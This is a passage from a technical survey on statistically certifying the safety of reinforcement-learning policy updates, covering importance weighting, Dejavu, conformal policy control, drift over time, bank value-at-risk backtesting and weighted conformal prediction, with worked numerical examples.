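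| 100 | 0.61 | 13,781 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ | 20,959 |

The mean weight is 1 for trajectories of any length, but after 1,000 steps a typical trajectory has a weight of only 0.007. The average therefore depends on very rare trajectories with very large weights. A common rule of thumb for the equivalent number of direct trials is the number of trajectories divided by the mean of the squared weights. For 10,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps, this is about half a trial.

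### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses importance weighting to build a test that a policy must pass before release. The developer chooses a minimum performance and the maximum probability δ that the algorithm returns a policy below it. The algorithm then returns either a policy that passes the test or "No Solution Found".

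The algorithm uses one fifth of the data to find a single candidate policy and the rest to test it. This separation matters because a developer who tests two policies on the same data and releases either one that passes can have an error rate as high as 2δ.

The test needs a confidence bound on the weighted average, and Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute one. In a simulation with heavy-tailed data and a permitted error rate of 5 percent, a concentration inequality from their companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), produced no errors in 100,000 trials at each sample size. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but its bound is so loose that the test rejects many good policies. A t-test and a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, gave tighter bounds. Either can exceed the permitted error rate for some distributions,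 so the researchers call algorithms that use them "semi-safe".

The original test puts a lower bound on reward. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the same approach to a safety cost, using a t-test to set an upper bound. Cutting off extreme weighted values makes the estimate more stable but also lowers it. This is cautious for reward, but for cost it makes a policy look safer than it is. The estimate is also too low when the old policy never takes an action that the new one uses, because the data then leave out that action's reward or cost.

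Thomas and colleagues also described a version that repeats the process, and stated that its probability of accepting any bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100 percent after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) estimates a model of the environment instead of using importance weights, and keeps to the old policy where data are scarce. The paper notes that importance weighting has high variance but doesn't depend on such a model.

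### Dejavu

In November 2026, Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, presented Dejavu, a procedure with one guarantee for an unlimited series of updates. It starts with a safe policy already in production, meaning real use, and works as follows:

1. The developer trains a candidate in a simulator, starting from the current policy and penalizing large departures from it, and then freezes the candidate.
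2. The current policy continues to operate, and the developer records its trajectories. The candidate does not act yet.
3. The developer multiplies the cost at each step by the product of the action ratios up to that step, which may not exceed a fixed cap, and adds up the results with the usual discounting. Later ratios are unnecessary because later actions can't affect an earlier cost.
4. A statistical test compares the average weighted cost with the cost limit after each new batch of trajectories.
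5. If the candidate passes, it replaces the current policy and the developer starts a new set of recordings. If it fails, the current policy stays in use, and the developer can reuse the recordings to test the next candidate.

Simulator errors don't invalidate the test, because it uses costs from production. A poor simulator produces worse candidates, which need more data to pass or never pass.

The test in step 4 is a betting confidence sequence. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the candidate's mean cost is below the limit. Let Y be a trajectory's weighted cost divided by the largest value it could take, and let m be the cost limit divided by the same value. Each trajectory multiplies the gambler's money by

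1 + λ(m − Y),

where λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler sets before seeing the trajectory. If the candidate's mean cost is at or above the limit, the bets don't make money on average. The probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The candidate passes when the money reaches that amount, which is 20 units for α = 0.05. This bound holds for all sample sizes at once, so the developer can check after every batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes. With an ordinary fixed-sample test, repeated checking would raise the error rate.

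A large cap on the weights makes the test slow. One experiment below has a cost limit of 5 and a cap of 2.72, so a trajectory's weighted cost could in theory reach 272. As a result, even a trajectory with no cost increases the gambler's money by only 0.94 percent. At the first test's error level, a candidate needs at least 427 trajectories to pass, even if none has any cost. A candidate with an expected cost of 4 is safe, but it would need more than 2,100 trajectories on average if the cap never took effect. The experiment allowed only 1,024 new trajectories per test, so a refusal doesn't imply that a policy is unsafe.

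### A lifetime error budget

To limit the total error, the developer fixes a lifetime budget α and divides it among the tests. The simplest version gives test k, counting from zero, the share

1/((k + 1)(k + 2)).

The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Each equals 1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2), so all terms in their sum cancel except the initial 1. With α = 0.075, the error level is 0.0375 for the first test and 0.0000074 for the hundredth. The amount of data depends on the logarithm of the error level, so the hundredth test needs only about 3.6 times as many trajectories as the first for a similar candidate.

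Dejavu divides the error budget more efficiently. It assigns each share to the whole period between two successful updates and reserves part of that share for further candidates in case the first one fails. When a candidate passes, its test's error level carries over to the next period. This is valid because the guarantee concerns whether the developer ever deploys an unsafe policy. If the new policy is safe, no error has occurred and the error level is still available; if it is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed and further errors make no difference. During an unbroken series of successful updates, the error level per test approaches 0.65α instead of zero.

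Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit is at most α plus the probability that the initial policy was unsafe. In their experiments, these two terms were 0.075 and 0.025, so the probability of ever deploying such a policy was at most 10 percent.

### Dejavu in three simulated tasks

Each of the three experiments used one simulator for training and a less favourable one as the production environment. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a running robot incurs a cost when it exceeds 3.21 metres per second. In PointGoal, an agent must reach a goal without entering hazard zones. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small frozen lake and incurs a cost for each visit to an icy tile. The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times, with up to 50 tests per run (40 for IcyLake).

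| | HalfCheetahVelocity | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Production steps available | 10 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Steps used by Dejavu | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |
| Steps used by high-confidence policy improvement | 9.86 million | 9.86 million | 0.98 million |
| Average weight after capping | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Dejavu stayed within its lifetime limit on violations in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement was also safe but hardly improved the policy. SPiDR, which penalizes disagreement between simulators, was safe and used production data only from tuning trials. CPO, which trained directly in production, earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit.

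Tangri and Calliess don't report how many candidates Dejavu refused, so the results don't show how often the test rejected an unsafe policy or a safe one. Twenty runs are also too few to confirm a 10 percent limit on violations. Even if no run had a violation, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the violation rate would be 14 percent.

The last row of the table shows that the experiments did not meet the theorem's assumption that no weight ever exceeds the cap. Under that assumption, the average weight is exactly 1. In HalfCheetahVelocity it was 0.80, so capping removed a fifth of the total weight and made the candidates' estimated costs too low. If the average were 0.80 at every step, the paper's bound would allow a hidden cost of up to 20, four times the cost limit. The corresponding figures are 8 for PointGoal, which equals the limit, and about 1.3 for IcyLake, just below it. These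 worst-case figures would be smaller if most of the lost weight came late in a run, when discounting reduces costs. But without a smaller bound on the hidden cost, the theorem does not guarantee the policies' good record in these tasks, which is supported only by tests.

Capping each step's ratio, instead of the product of the ratios, would make the problem worse. With a cap of 1 per step, the estimate could not reflect any increase in cost from the current policy to the candidate.

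### Conformal policy control

Dejavu either accepts an update or refuses it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) allows part of an update to be accepted by limiting how far the new policy can depart from a safe one. The method applies when the agent sees a context and chooses one action, though that action may be a long sequence such as a protein design.

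The deployed policy gives each action a probability proportional to

min(new policy's probability, β × safe policy's probability).

A small β keeps the agent close to the safe policy, and a large one lets it follow the new policy. Here is an example with three actions and β = 2:

| Action | Safe policy | New policy | After the cap | Deployed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
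| B | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The last column shows the capped probabilities divided by their sum, 0.40. After this division, actions B and C are five times as probable as under the safe policy, although β is only 2. If A never causes a violation, B causes one 10 percent of the time and C causes one 50 percent of the time, then the violation rate is 1.4 percent for the safe policy, 28 percent for the new policy and 7 percent for the deployed policy.

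The agent can follow the deployed policy by rejection sampling, without calculating the last column, which would be impossible with billions of potential actions. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability β × (safe probability)/(new probability), capped at 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example, the agent accepts every A, 60 percent of Bs and 4 percent of Cs, and needs an average of 2.5 draws per accepted action.

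To choose β, the developer starts with a very small value and works upwards. For each value, the developer averages the losses recorded under the safe policy, weighted to match the policy that would result, and includes one unseen case with the worst possible loss. The developer stops when this average exceeds the permitted risk α and uses the last value that met the limit. Testing every β and picking the largest that looks safe would favour values whose risk is underestimated by chance in the data.

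With a maximum loss of B, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × s.

Here s is the relative change in β if one recorded case were different. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and s = 0.05, the expected loss can reach 0.24. After several updates, the exact weights require a sum over every order in which the data could have arisen. This is too slow to compute, so the researchers use an approximation that the theorem doesn't cover.

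They tested their methods on three tasks:

- In medical question answering, they set a threshold for removing doubtful claims from a language model's answers. The share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below the target in tests on 25 random splits of the data. This task involved no policy update.
- In active learning, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. The permitted rate of infeasible choices was 20 percent, and the method met it while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the limit.
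- In a simulated version of biological sequence design, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols over several rounds of training. Without the limit, more than 80 percent of its proposals became infeasible. The method controlled this rate, and with α above 0.6 it could find slightly better sequences than the unrestricted model.

A tolerance of 60 percent is reasonable when an infeasible design only wastes an evaluation, but a limit of 0.001 needs far more data because the unseen case alone can reach that limit. If the unseen case has a weight of 5 and the recorded cases have an average weight of 1, the developer needs at least 4,995 recorded cases, none with a violation.

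### Control with high probability

Like the basic conformal rule, conformal policy control guarantees its limit only on average over possible calibration sets. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the probability that a deployed policy's risk exceeds α at or below δ in each round.

The method estimates the risk of every policy in a finite set of candidates. It then simulates random errors in these estimates to find a margin that, with probability 1 − δ, covers the largest underestimate across all candidates. The developer may deploy any candidate whose estimated risk plus this margin is at most α. If no candidate qualifies, the agent uses a known safe policy.

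A breast cancer diagnosis task limited the share of missed cancers to 4 percent, with δ = 0.1. The algorithm started with 50 cases and received 20 more per round. Other tasks set 10 percent limits on the chance of choosing the worst investment (δ = 0.1) and on a language model's error rate for the questions it answered (δ = 0.2). The method met its targets in repeated trials and had the lowest risk of the methods compared. In a separate test on medical claims, the earlier conformal method kept the risk below the limit less often than required.

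The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning the error probability approaches δ or less as the number of rounds grows. It gives no definite bound for the early rounds, when the data are fewest. It also applies to each round separately, so with δ = 0.1, an average of five policies in 50 rounds could exceed the limit. The method therefore doesn't solve the problem of repeated tests, which Dejavu's lifetime budget addresses.

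### What the tests take for granted

Importance weights correct only for changes in the agent's actions. If the warehouse ramp wears down and the robot starts to tip over on one ramp run in five, the weighted estimate from old recordings is still 5 percent, while the true rate is 10 percent. Pedestrians who react only to a car's visible movements cause no such error, because their rule of behaviour cancels out of the weights, as the rest of the environment does. They do cause an error if they change that rule after learning how the updated car drives. Tangri and Calliess list changing dynamics as a limitation of Dejavu, as well as systems that run continuously and never restart from a fixed distribution of states. Prinster and colleagues say their method may also need recalibration if the contexts change.

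The developer must also know the probability of each action the agent took. If a shield replaces some of the policy's choices, the probabilities must describe the policy and shield together. Data from a policy that always chooses the same action in a given state provide no information about how an update that chooses another would perform there. Randomizing the old policy's actions solves this but may be unsafe in a dangerous state.

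Dejavu also requires that engineers not use the current policy's production data, or the results of tests on those data, to train or select a candidate. Engineers could easily break this condition. If a recording shows the robot tipping over and the team corrects the fault in response, the same recordings can't provide a valid test of the correction.

Dejavu and conformal policy control also need a safe policy to start from, and Guo and colleagues' method needs one to fall back on. Dejavu can check the initial policy on its own trajectories, which took 256 runs in each of the two robot tasks. Conformal policy control assumes that the initial policy meets the limit. Prinster and colleagues note that a developer who knows little about the initial policy's risk can choose a loose limit, but the guarantee for later policies is then equally loose.

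### From average cost to CVaR

Dejavu and conformal policy control both limit expected loss. A chance constraint fits this form, because if trajectories with a violation have a loss of 1 and all others have a loss of 0, the expected loss is the violation probability. With this loss, no discounting and the same cap on weights, Dejavu's test would need about 16,300 violation-free trajectories from the current policy to certify the candidate at a violation rate of 0.001 with α = 0.05. Direct trials of the candidate would need only 2,995, but the candidate would have to run before it was certified.

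For CVaR, the developer can combine importance weighting with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For any fixed threshold z,

CVaR_β under the new policy ≤ z + E_old[w × max(C − z, 0)]/β.

CVaR is therefore at most ℓ if the weighted average of max(C − z, 0) is at most β(ℓ − z). The developer must choose z before seeing the test data and must know an upper bound on the cost. The weight must cover the whole trajectory, because the total cost is known only at the end.

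This test would need far more data. Suppose total cost can't exceed 100, ℓ is 10, β is 0.05 and z is 5, with the same cap of 2.72 and α = 0.05. The candidate then needs at least 6,185 trajectories to pass, even if none costs more than 5. To pass a limit of 10 on expected cost, it needs at least 159 trajectories, even if none has any cost. Capping also does more damage here, because an update that makes a catastrophe more likely gives high weights to the trajectories that lead to it, and the cap reduces those weights.

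Neither Tangri and Calliess nor Prinster and colleagues provide a CVaR version. Li and colleagues' lending procedure limits CVaR through a series of updates, but it adjusts only a single approval threshold.

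## Drift over time and the record of bank risk limits

A policy can become less safe even if nobody updates it. A delivery robot's wheels wear down, its battery weakens and its streets get busier, so a certificate from March may no longer hold in October.

The usual model for drift over time is a nonstationary decision process, which consists of a separate decision process for each episode. The states and actions stay the same, but the transition probabilities, rewards and costs can differ between episodes. Even under a fixed policy, each episode then has its own trajectory distribution.

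### Variation budgets

If the next episode can differ from earlier ones in any way, past data place no limit on its risk. Theorists therefore assume a variation budget, which caps the sum of the changes from each episode to the next over a period.

Suppose a certificate is correct on the first day of use, and the trajectory distribution then changes by at most 0.0001 per day in total variation. If the certified failure probability is ε = 0.001, the failure rate after n days is at most 0.001 + 0.0001n, which reaches 0.01 after 90 days. This bound adds up all daily changes, so it counts both the shift from summer to winter and the shift back, even though the summer distribution returns.

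*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) proves what a learning agent can achieve under a known budget. The algorithm estimates rewards and constraints only from episodes since its last restart, so old data don't distort its estimates for long. It restarts more often when the budget is larger. It also periodically resets the policy to choose every action with equal probability, which would be dangerous on many physical machines.

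The guarantee limits the sum of the constraint violations over M episodes. In the version for a finite number of states, which assumes that some policy always satisfies the constraint with a known margin to spare, the bound on the average violation per episode is proportional to

(B/M)^(1/3),

apart from logarithmic factors. B is the budget for changes in the environment plus a separate budget for changes in the best policy. If B stays fixed, eight times as many episodes halve the bound. If the environment keeps changing at the same rate, B grows in step with M and the bound never shrinks.

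Episodes that do better than required can offset violations in this sum. Ding and Lavaei defend this for supply chains and energy systems, where a later surplus can make up for a shortage. For a robot, later safe driving doesn't undo a collision. The constraint also applies to an expected total, and *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet such a limit and still take isolated unsafe actions.

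A variation budget can include abrupt changes, but it doesn't limit the immediate harm they do. Suppose a robot has a failure rate of 0.001 for 990 episodes, then a sensor breaks and the rate is 0.5 for the last ten. The average over the 1,000 episodes is about 0.006, but the robot is likely to fail about five times in the last ten. If nobody expected the break, the assumed budget was probably too small, in which case the long-run guarantee no longer applies either.

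Ding and Lavaei assume that an outside source supplies the budget. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) does not require the budget in advance, but it addresses a simpler problem without states. Its guarantees still depend on how much the environment changes, and they also cover cumulative violations.

### Forecasting gradual change

A developer who expects gradual change can try to forecast it. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) first shows why assuming that the environment changes slowly does not give a useful guarantee. If transition probabilities change by at most 0.001 per episode (summed over next states), rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.99, a policy's expected return can change by up to 9.9 per episode. Returns range from −100 to 100, so after 21 episodes the bound no longer rules out any possible return.

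The SPIN method assumes that a policy's performance follows a smooth trend over time. For both the candidate policy and the current one, it uses importance weights to estimate how the policy would have performed in each past episode, fits a curve to these estimates and extends it into the future. The candidate replaces the current policy only if the lower confidence bound on its future performance is above the upper bound for the current policy.

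Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose user had seasonal interests. The permitted probability of switching to a worse policy was 5 percent. The table shows how often each method made such a switch.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Safety test that assumes no change | Forecast without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
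| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The test that assumes no change did worst when change was slow. Fast change made its estimates so variable that it approved few updates, but under slow change the estimates varied little enough that it approved bad ones. SPIN slightly exceeded its target at the higher speeds, which the theory allows because SPIN's confidence intervals are exact only in the limit of unlimited data.

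SPIN's guarantee requires that the agent's own actions don't cause the drift and that performance never jumps. If a robot has had a steady failure rate for 300 days and a sensor breaks on day 301, the forecast for that day is the old rate. More data from before the break would only narrow the confidence interval around that rate. The guarantee also only compares the new policy with the current one, so it can hold while both become dangerous.

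### How banks check their limits

Banks have used value at risk to limit trading losses since the early 1990s. Each day a bank estimates the loss that its portfolio has a 1 percent chance of exceeding the next day. Banks compare each estimate with the actual result, which is called backtesting, and a day when the loss exceeds the estimate is an exception. A correct model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, roughly a year.

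US rules base the comparison on the portfolio the bank held when it made the estimate and leave out fees and any trades made during the next day. The portfolio is therefore fixed for the day, like a frozen policy, so traders can't cause or prevent an exception by changing it.

The bank must hold capital equal to a multiple of its risk estimates, plus some other charges, and the multiplier rises with the number of exceptions. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) lists the multipliers. The last column adds the probability of each number of exceptions if the model is correct and exceptions are independent.

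| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Probability under a correct model |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | 89.2% |
| 5 | 3.40 | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 2.7% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 0.3% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 0.08% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.02% |

The test is weak over a single year. A model with a true exception rate of 2 percent, twice the intended rate, still has a 44 percent chance of avoiding a higher multiplier.

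### The record in 2007–08 and March 2020

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) studied five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Most had almost no exceptions before June 2007 and far too many afterwards. *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*, in the trade publication FX Markets, reported a similar change at two Swiss banks, including the first exceptions at UBS since 1998. The table compares these counts with those Abboud and colleagues collected for early 2020.

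| Banks and period | Exceptions expected per bank | Exceptions observed per bank |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, third quarter of 2007 | 0.6 | 16 |
| Credit Suisse, third quarter of 2007 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Three large US banks, from June 2007 | 2.5 per 250 days | 7 to 10 per 250 days |
| A fourth large US bank, from June 2007 | 2.5 per 250 days | 12 or 13 per 250 days |
| A fifth large US bank, from June 2007 | 2.5 per 250 days | 25 per 250 days |
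| Nine systemically important US banks, first quarter of 2020 | 0.6 | 6.3 |

The US figures for 2007–08 probably understate the problem, because those banks counted fees and other income that offset trading losses.

Over the whole period, before and during the crisis, four of the five US banks had exception rates that were not significantly different from 1 percent. The quiet years kept the long-run average about right, but nearly all the exceptions came during the crisis, when the banks were least able to absorb losses. Guarantees on the long-run violation rate allow this pattern, including the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts an error margin after each outcome.

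The banks' loss estimates rose too slowly. Three of the five banks used historical simulation, which applies past market movements to today's portfolio and takes the loss at the 1 percent mark. The five banks' data windows averaged about three years, or 750 trading days, so a month after markets become more volatile, only about 20 of those days reflect the new conditions. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that the estimates were too high again after the crisis.

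Models that adjust quickly to recent volatility had fewer exceptions, but still too many. Abboud and colleagues tested several on a simple mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds in the first quarter of 2020. The best models had six exceptions, compared with nine for historical simulation. One of these models had nine when its parameters were fixed at their 2019 values, so volatility's response to shocks may have changed too. The estimated response to a recent shock rose from 0.29 to 0.39, but with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.11, the increase could be due to chance.

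Abboud and colleagues conclude that unusual markets caused most of the exceptions, not poor models. That matters when a regulator decides whether to penalize a bank. It makes no difference to the guarantee, because losses exceeded the limit about ten times as often as promised in either case. (The largest banks still made money overall, because gains on new trades more than covered the losses on existing positions.)

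US regulators froze the multipliers at their December 2019 values and later excluded all exceptions between 6 and 27 March 2020. The freeze reduced required capital by about $3.3 billion, or 9 percent of the total for market risk. Regulators feared that higher requirements would make banks trade and lend less during the downturn. For the same reason, the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) temporarily let firms offset the effect of new exceptions.

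### From value at risk to expected shortfall

In response to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, added a capital charge in 2009 based on a past period of stress. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) then proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall, the banks' name for CVaR, mainly because value at risk ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold.

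The new measure, expected shortfall, averages the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes. For normally distributed losses, it is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, almost the same as value at risk at 99 percent, which is 2.33. The gap is larger when extreme losses are more common. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of such losses, expected shortfall is 11 percent higher than value at risk. A bank that takes on a small chance of an enormous loss therefore needs more capital, even if its value at risk stays the same.

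Expected shortfall is an average under a particular distribution. Suppose a bank's daily losses are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $10 million. Its value at risk is $23.3 million and its expected shortfall is $23.4 million. If volatility doubles, losses exceed the old value at risk on about 31 days in 250 and the old expected shortfall on about 30. The true expected shortfall is now $46.8 million, but the bank will not know this until its data include enough days at the new volatility.

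O'Brien and Szerszen found this problem in real trading results. Their estimates of expected shortfall were reasonably close to the average loss on exception days before the crisis, but too low during it.

The Committee addressed the change of distribution separately by requiring banks to calculate expected shortfall from a period of severe stress. Banks search a history going back at least to 2005 for the 12 months that would have been worst for their current portfolio. If volatility in those months was three times its present level, the bank in the example would have to use $70.1 million instead of $23.4 million. The larger figure covers any later market that is no worse for the bank than the chosen year. The rule is also less likely to force banks to raise capital in the middle of a crisis, because the figure is already based on one.

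The next crisis may be worse than the last, or hit different markets. On its worst day in early 2020, the S&P 500 share index fell by 12 percent, twice the fall that marked the worst 1 percent of days in 2007–09. A month earlier, the Federal Reserve had published a severe scenario for its stress tests, in which the extra yield on five-year municipal bonds rose by 0.28 percentage points. It actually rose by 2.15 points. (The cost of insuring corporate bonds against default rose less than in the scenario.)

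Historical prices can also show no sign of a risk. The Basel Committee notes that some complex credit products had very stable prices before 2007, although traders and regulators already considered them hard to sell. No average of those prices would have shown how far they could fall.

Expected shortfall is also harder to check. *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* reports the mathematician Paul Embrechts's objection that the measure can't be properly backtested. The new rules still test expected-shortfall models by counting value-at-risk exceptions. But these counts don't measure the size of the losses, so policies A and B in the earlier table would get the same result.

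### When risk limits cause selling

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, argue that when many traders follow similar limits, it is a mistake to assume, as backtesting does, that markets are like the weather and don't respond to forecasts. If prices fall and traders reach their limits, they have to sell, which lowers prices further and pushes other traders over their limits. They call this risk endogenous because the market itself creates or amplifies it.

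Their analogy is London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in June 2000 and swayed so much that it had to close. If thousands of people walk independently, the chance that they all fall into step is close to zero. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which made it move more. In later tests, the sway increased sharply once more than 156 people were on the bridge.

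A similar threshold can arise in a market. Suppose every 1 percent fall in prices triggers sales that lower prices by another f percent. An initial fall of 1 percent then grows to 1/(1 − f) percent. This is 2 percent if f = 0.5 and 10 percent if f = 0.9, and at f = 1 the selling doesn't stop by itself. One bank's limit barely affects f, but the same limit at many banks with similar holdings can raise it a great deal. A risk estimate based on years when holdings were more varied would not reflect this increase.

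Danielsson and Shin's main example is the stock market crash of 1987. Investors with about $100 billion, around 3 percent of the market, followed a hedging rule that required them to sell as prices fell. In the three trading days before the crash, the rule required sales of about $12 billion, but investors had completed only about $4 billion. The rest had yet to be sold when the market opened on Monday, 19 October. Their paper also describes forced selling by hedge funds in 1998, including during the days in October when the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen.

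These cases show that mechanical selling can cause more selling, but they don't isolate the effect of value-at-risk limits. Banks didn't yet use such limits in 1987, and much of the selling in 1998 came from lenders' demands for more collateral. *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001) provides more direct support. In simulations of its model, widespread use of the limits led to lower prices, longer and deeper slumps, and higher volatility.

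In O'Brien and Szerszen's data, the five banks' risk estimates rose together during the crisis, but over months, and it is unclear whether such a slow rise could cause a sudden wave of selling. The slow rise is also why the estimates failed to warn of losses. A limit that reacts within days would be more accurate, but it would also make banks sell at the same time. A limit based on a fixed stress period avoids much of this trade-off but requires more capital in normal years.

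Danielsson and Shin accept that ordinary statistical methods work when traders have varied opinions and positions. They note that British regulators relaxed a solvency test for life insurers after the attacks of September 2001, and again when share prices fell in 2002, to avoid forced sales. Together with the measures of March 2020, this suggests that regulators take the feedback from forced sales seriously, but it also means that a limit may be suspended in the conditions it was meant for.

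### Comparison with learning agents

The banks' record is relevant to learning agents because both banks and developers must estimate a rare loss from past data and rely on that estimate in a later period. Banks had an advantage over a developer with a fixed certificate because they updated their estimates every day, but their exceptions still came in clusters. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) found that exceptions in the previous ten business days helped predict further ones. Any monitor that waits for failures has a similar detection delay, the time between a change and the alarm.

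Robots that share a policy can also create feedback like that between banks. If a thousand delivery robots all avoid a crowded street, they may crowd the next one. Testing a single robot would not reveal this, and the robots' failures would not be independent.

The size of the banks' errors does not predict the size of errors in robotics, because market volatility can more than double within weeks, while a warehouse floor may hardly change in a year. A bank also has capital to absorb losses beyond its risk limit, and regulators expect two or three such losses a year, whereas a single violation by a robot near people may cause an irreversible injury.

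Banks can also detect a failed limit much sooner than a policy's developer can. They know their profit or loss every day, and a 1 percent limit produces enough exceptions to count. A developer who runs one trajectory a day with a permitted failure rate of 0.001 would expect one violation in about 2.7 years. Even a policy that fails at five times that rate would have a 29 percent chance of completing 250 days without a violation.

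## Recalibrating a bound with conformal methods

Split conformal prediction sets a safety margin from forecast errors on held-out recordings, but its guarantee fails if the new error is not exchangeable with the recorded ones. A developer can respond by reweighting the old recordings to resemble the new conditions, widening the margin to cover a range of possible changes, or adjusting the margin as outcomes come in. In this section, a miss is an outcome that falls outside the margin, such as a pedestrian leaving the tube around the forecast path, and ε is the permitted miss rate.

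### Reweighting the recordings

Suppose a delivery robot forecasts its stopping distance, and each stop is scored by how far it overshoots the forecast. The developer has 1,000 recorded stops, 20 of them on ice, and wants a margin that at most 5 percent of stops will exceed. Next winter, one stop in five will be on ice. If every icy stop overshoots by more than any dry one, the usual rule sets the margin at the 951st smallest score, which comes from a dry stop. Every icy stop next winter would then exceed the margin, as would about 3 percent of dry stops, for a total miss rate of about 22 percent.

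Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for such a change with likelihood ratios. Each recording gets a weight that states how many times more common its conditions are in deployment than in the recordings. An icy stop here has a weight of 0.2/0.02 = 10, and a dry one has a weight of 0.8/0.98 = 0.82. The new stop also gets a weight, and because its score is still unknown, the method treats that score as infinite. The developer then:

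1. divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1;
2. sorts the scores from smallest to largest;
3. adds up the weights in that order until the total reaches 1 − ε, and uses the score at that point as the margin.

The dry stops contribute about 80 percent and each icy stop adds about one percentage point, so the total reaches 95 percent at the 16th smallest icy score. With this margin, the new outcome is a miss with probability at most ε, averaged over calibration sets and weather. Almost all the misses would occur on ice, where the robot would exceed the margin in about a quarter of its stops.

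The guarantee requires the correct likelihood ratio and recordings that could have included every condition that occurs in deployment. It also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of the conditions changes but the distribution of outcomes under each condition does not. Worn wheels, for instance, would break this assumption. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with a version for label shift, in which the frequency of the outcomes changes instead.

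### How many recordings remain

As with importance weighting, uneven weights reduce the amount of useful data. The same rule of thumb gives an effective sample size of

(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights).

For the 1,000 stops above, this is 377. In the robot's original example, only one run in 2,000 was icy, so an icy recording has a weight of 400. A set of 2,000 recordings with one icy run then has an effective sample size of about 25.

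The effect is worse for a new icy stop, whose margin is infinite. The stop's own weight is 400 out of a total of 2,400, or one sixth, and its assumed score is infinite. The recorded scores carry only the other five sixths of the weight, which is less than the required 95 percent. A finite margin for icy stops would take about 7,600 recordings at ε = 0.05 and about 400,000 at ε = 0.001.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to favour some conditions, set a target of 90 percent coverage (a miss rate of 10 percent), and repeated the test with 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2 percent of the resampled cases, and the weighted version covered 90.8 percent. Weighting made coverage vary more from split to split, entirely because it reduced the effective sample size.

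In practice the developer has to estimate the ratio, which takes data on deployment conditions but not on outcomes. To do this, the developer trains a classifier to tell deployment conditions from calibration conditions. If the classifier gives a recording a probability p of coming from deployment, the weight is p/(1 − p), apart from a constant that cancels out. With estimated weights, average coverage in the wing test was 91.0 percent. But one of the two classifiers, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which made the weight infinite, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 0.99. The test also favoured the other classifier, logistic regression, because the researchers had created the shift with a formula that logistic regression can fit exactly.

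For a robot, the relevant conditions may include everything that happens during a run. The ratios can then become as extreme as those between two policies, but the developer can at least calculate the policy ratios.

### Covering every distribution within a distance

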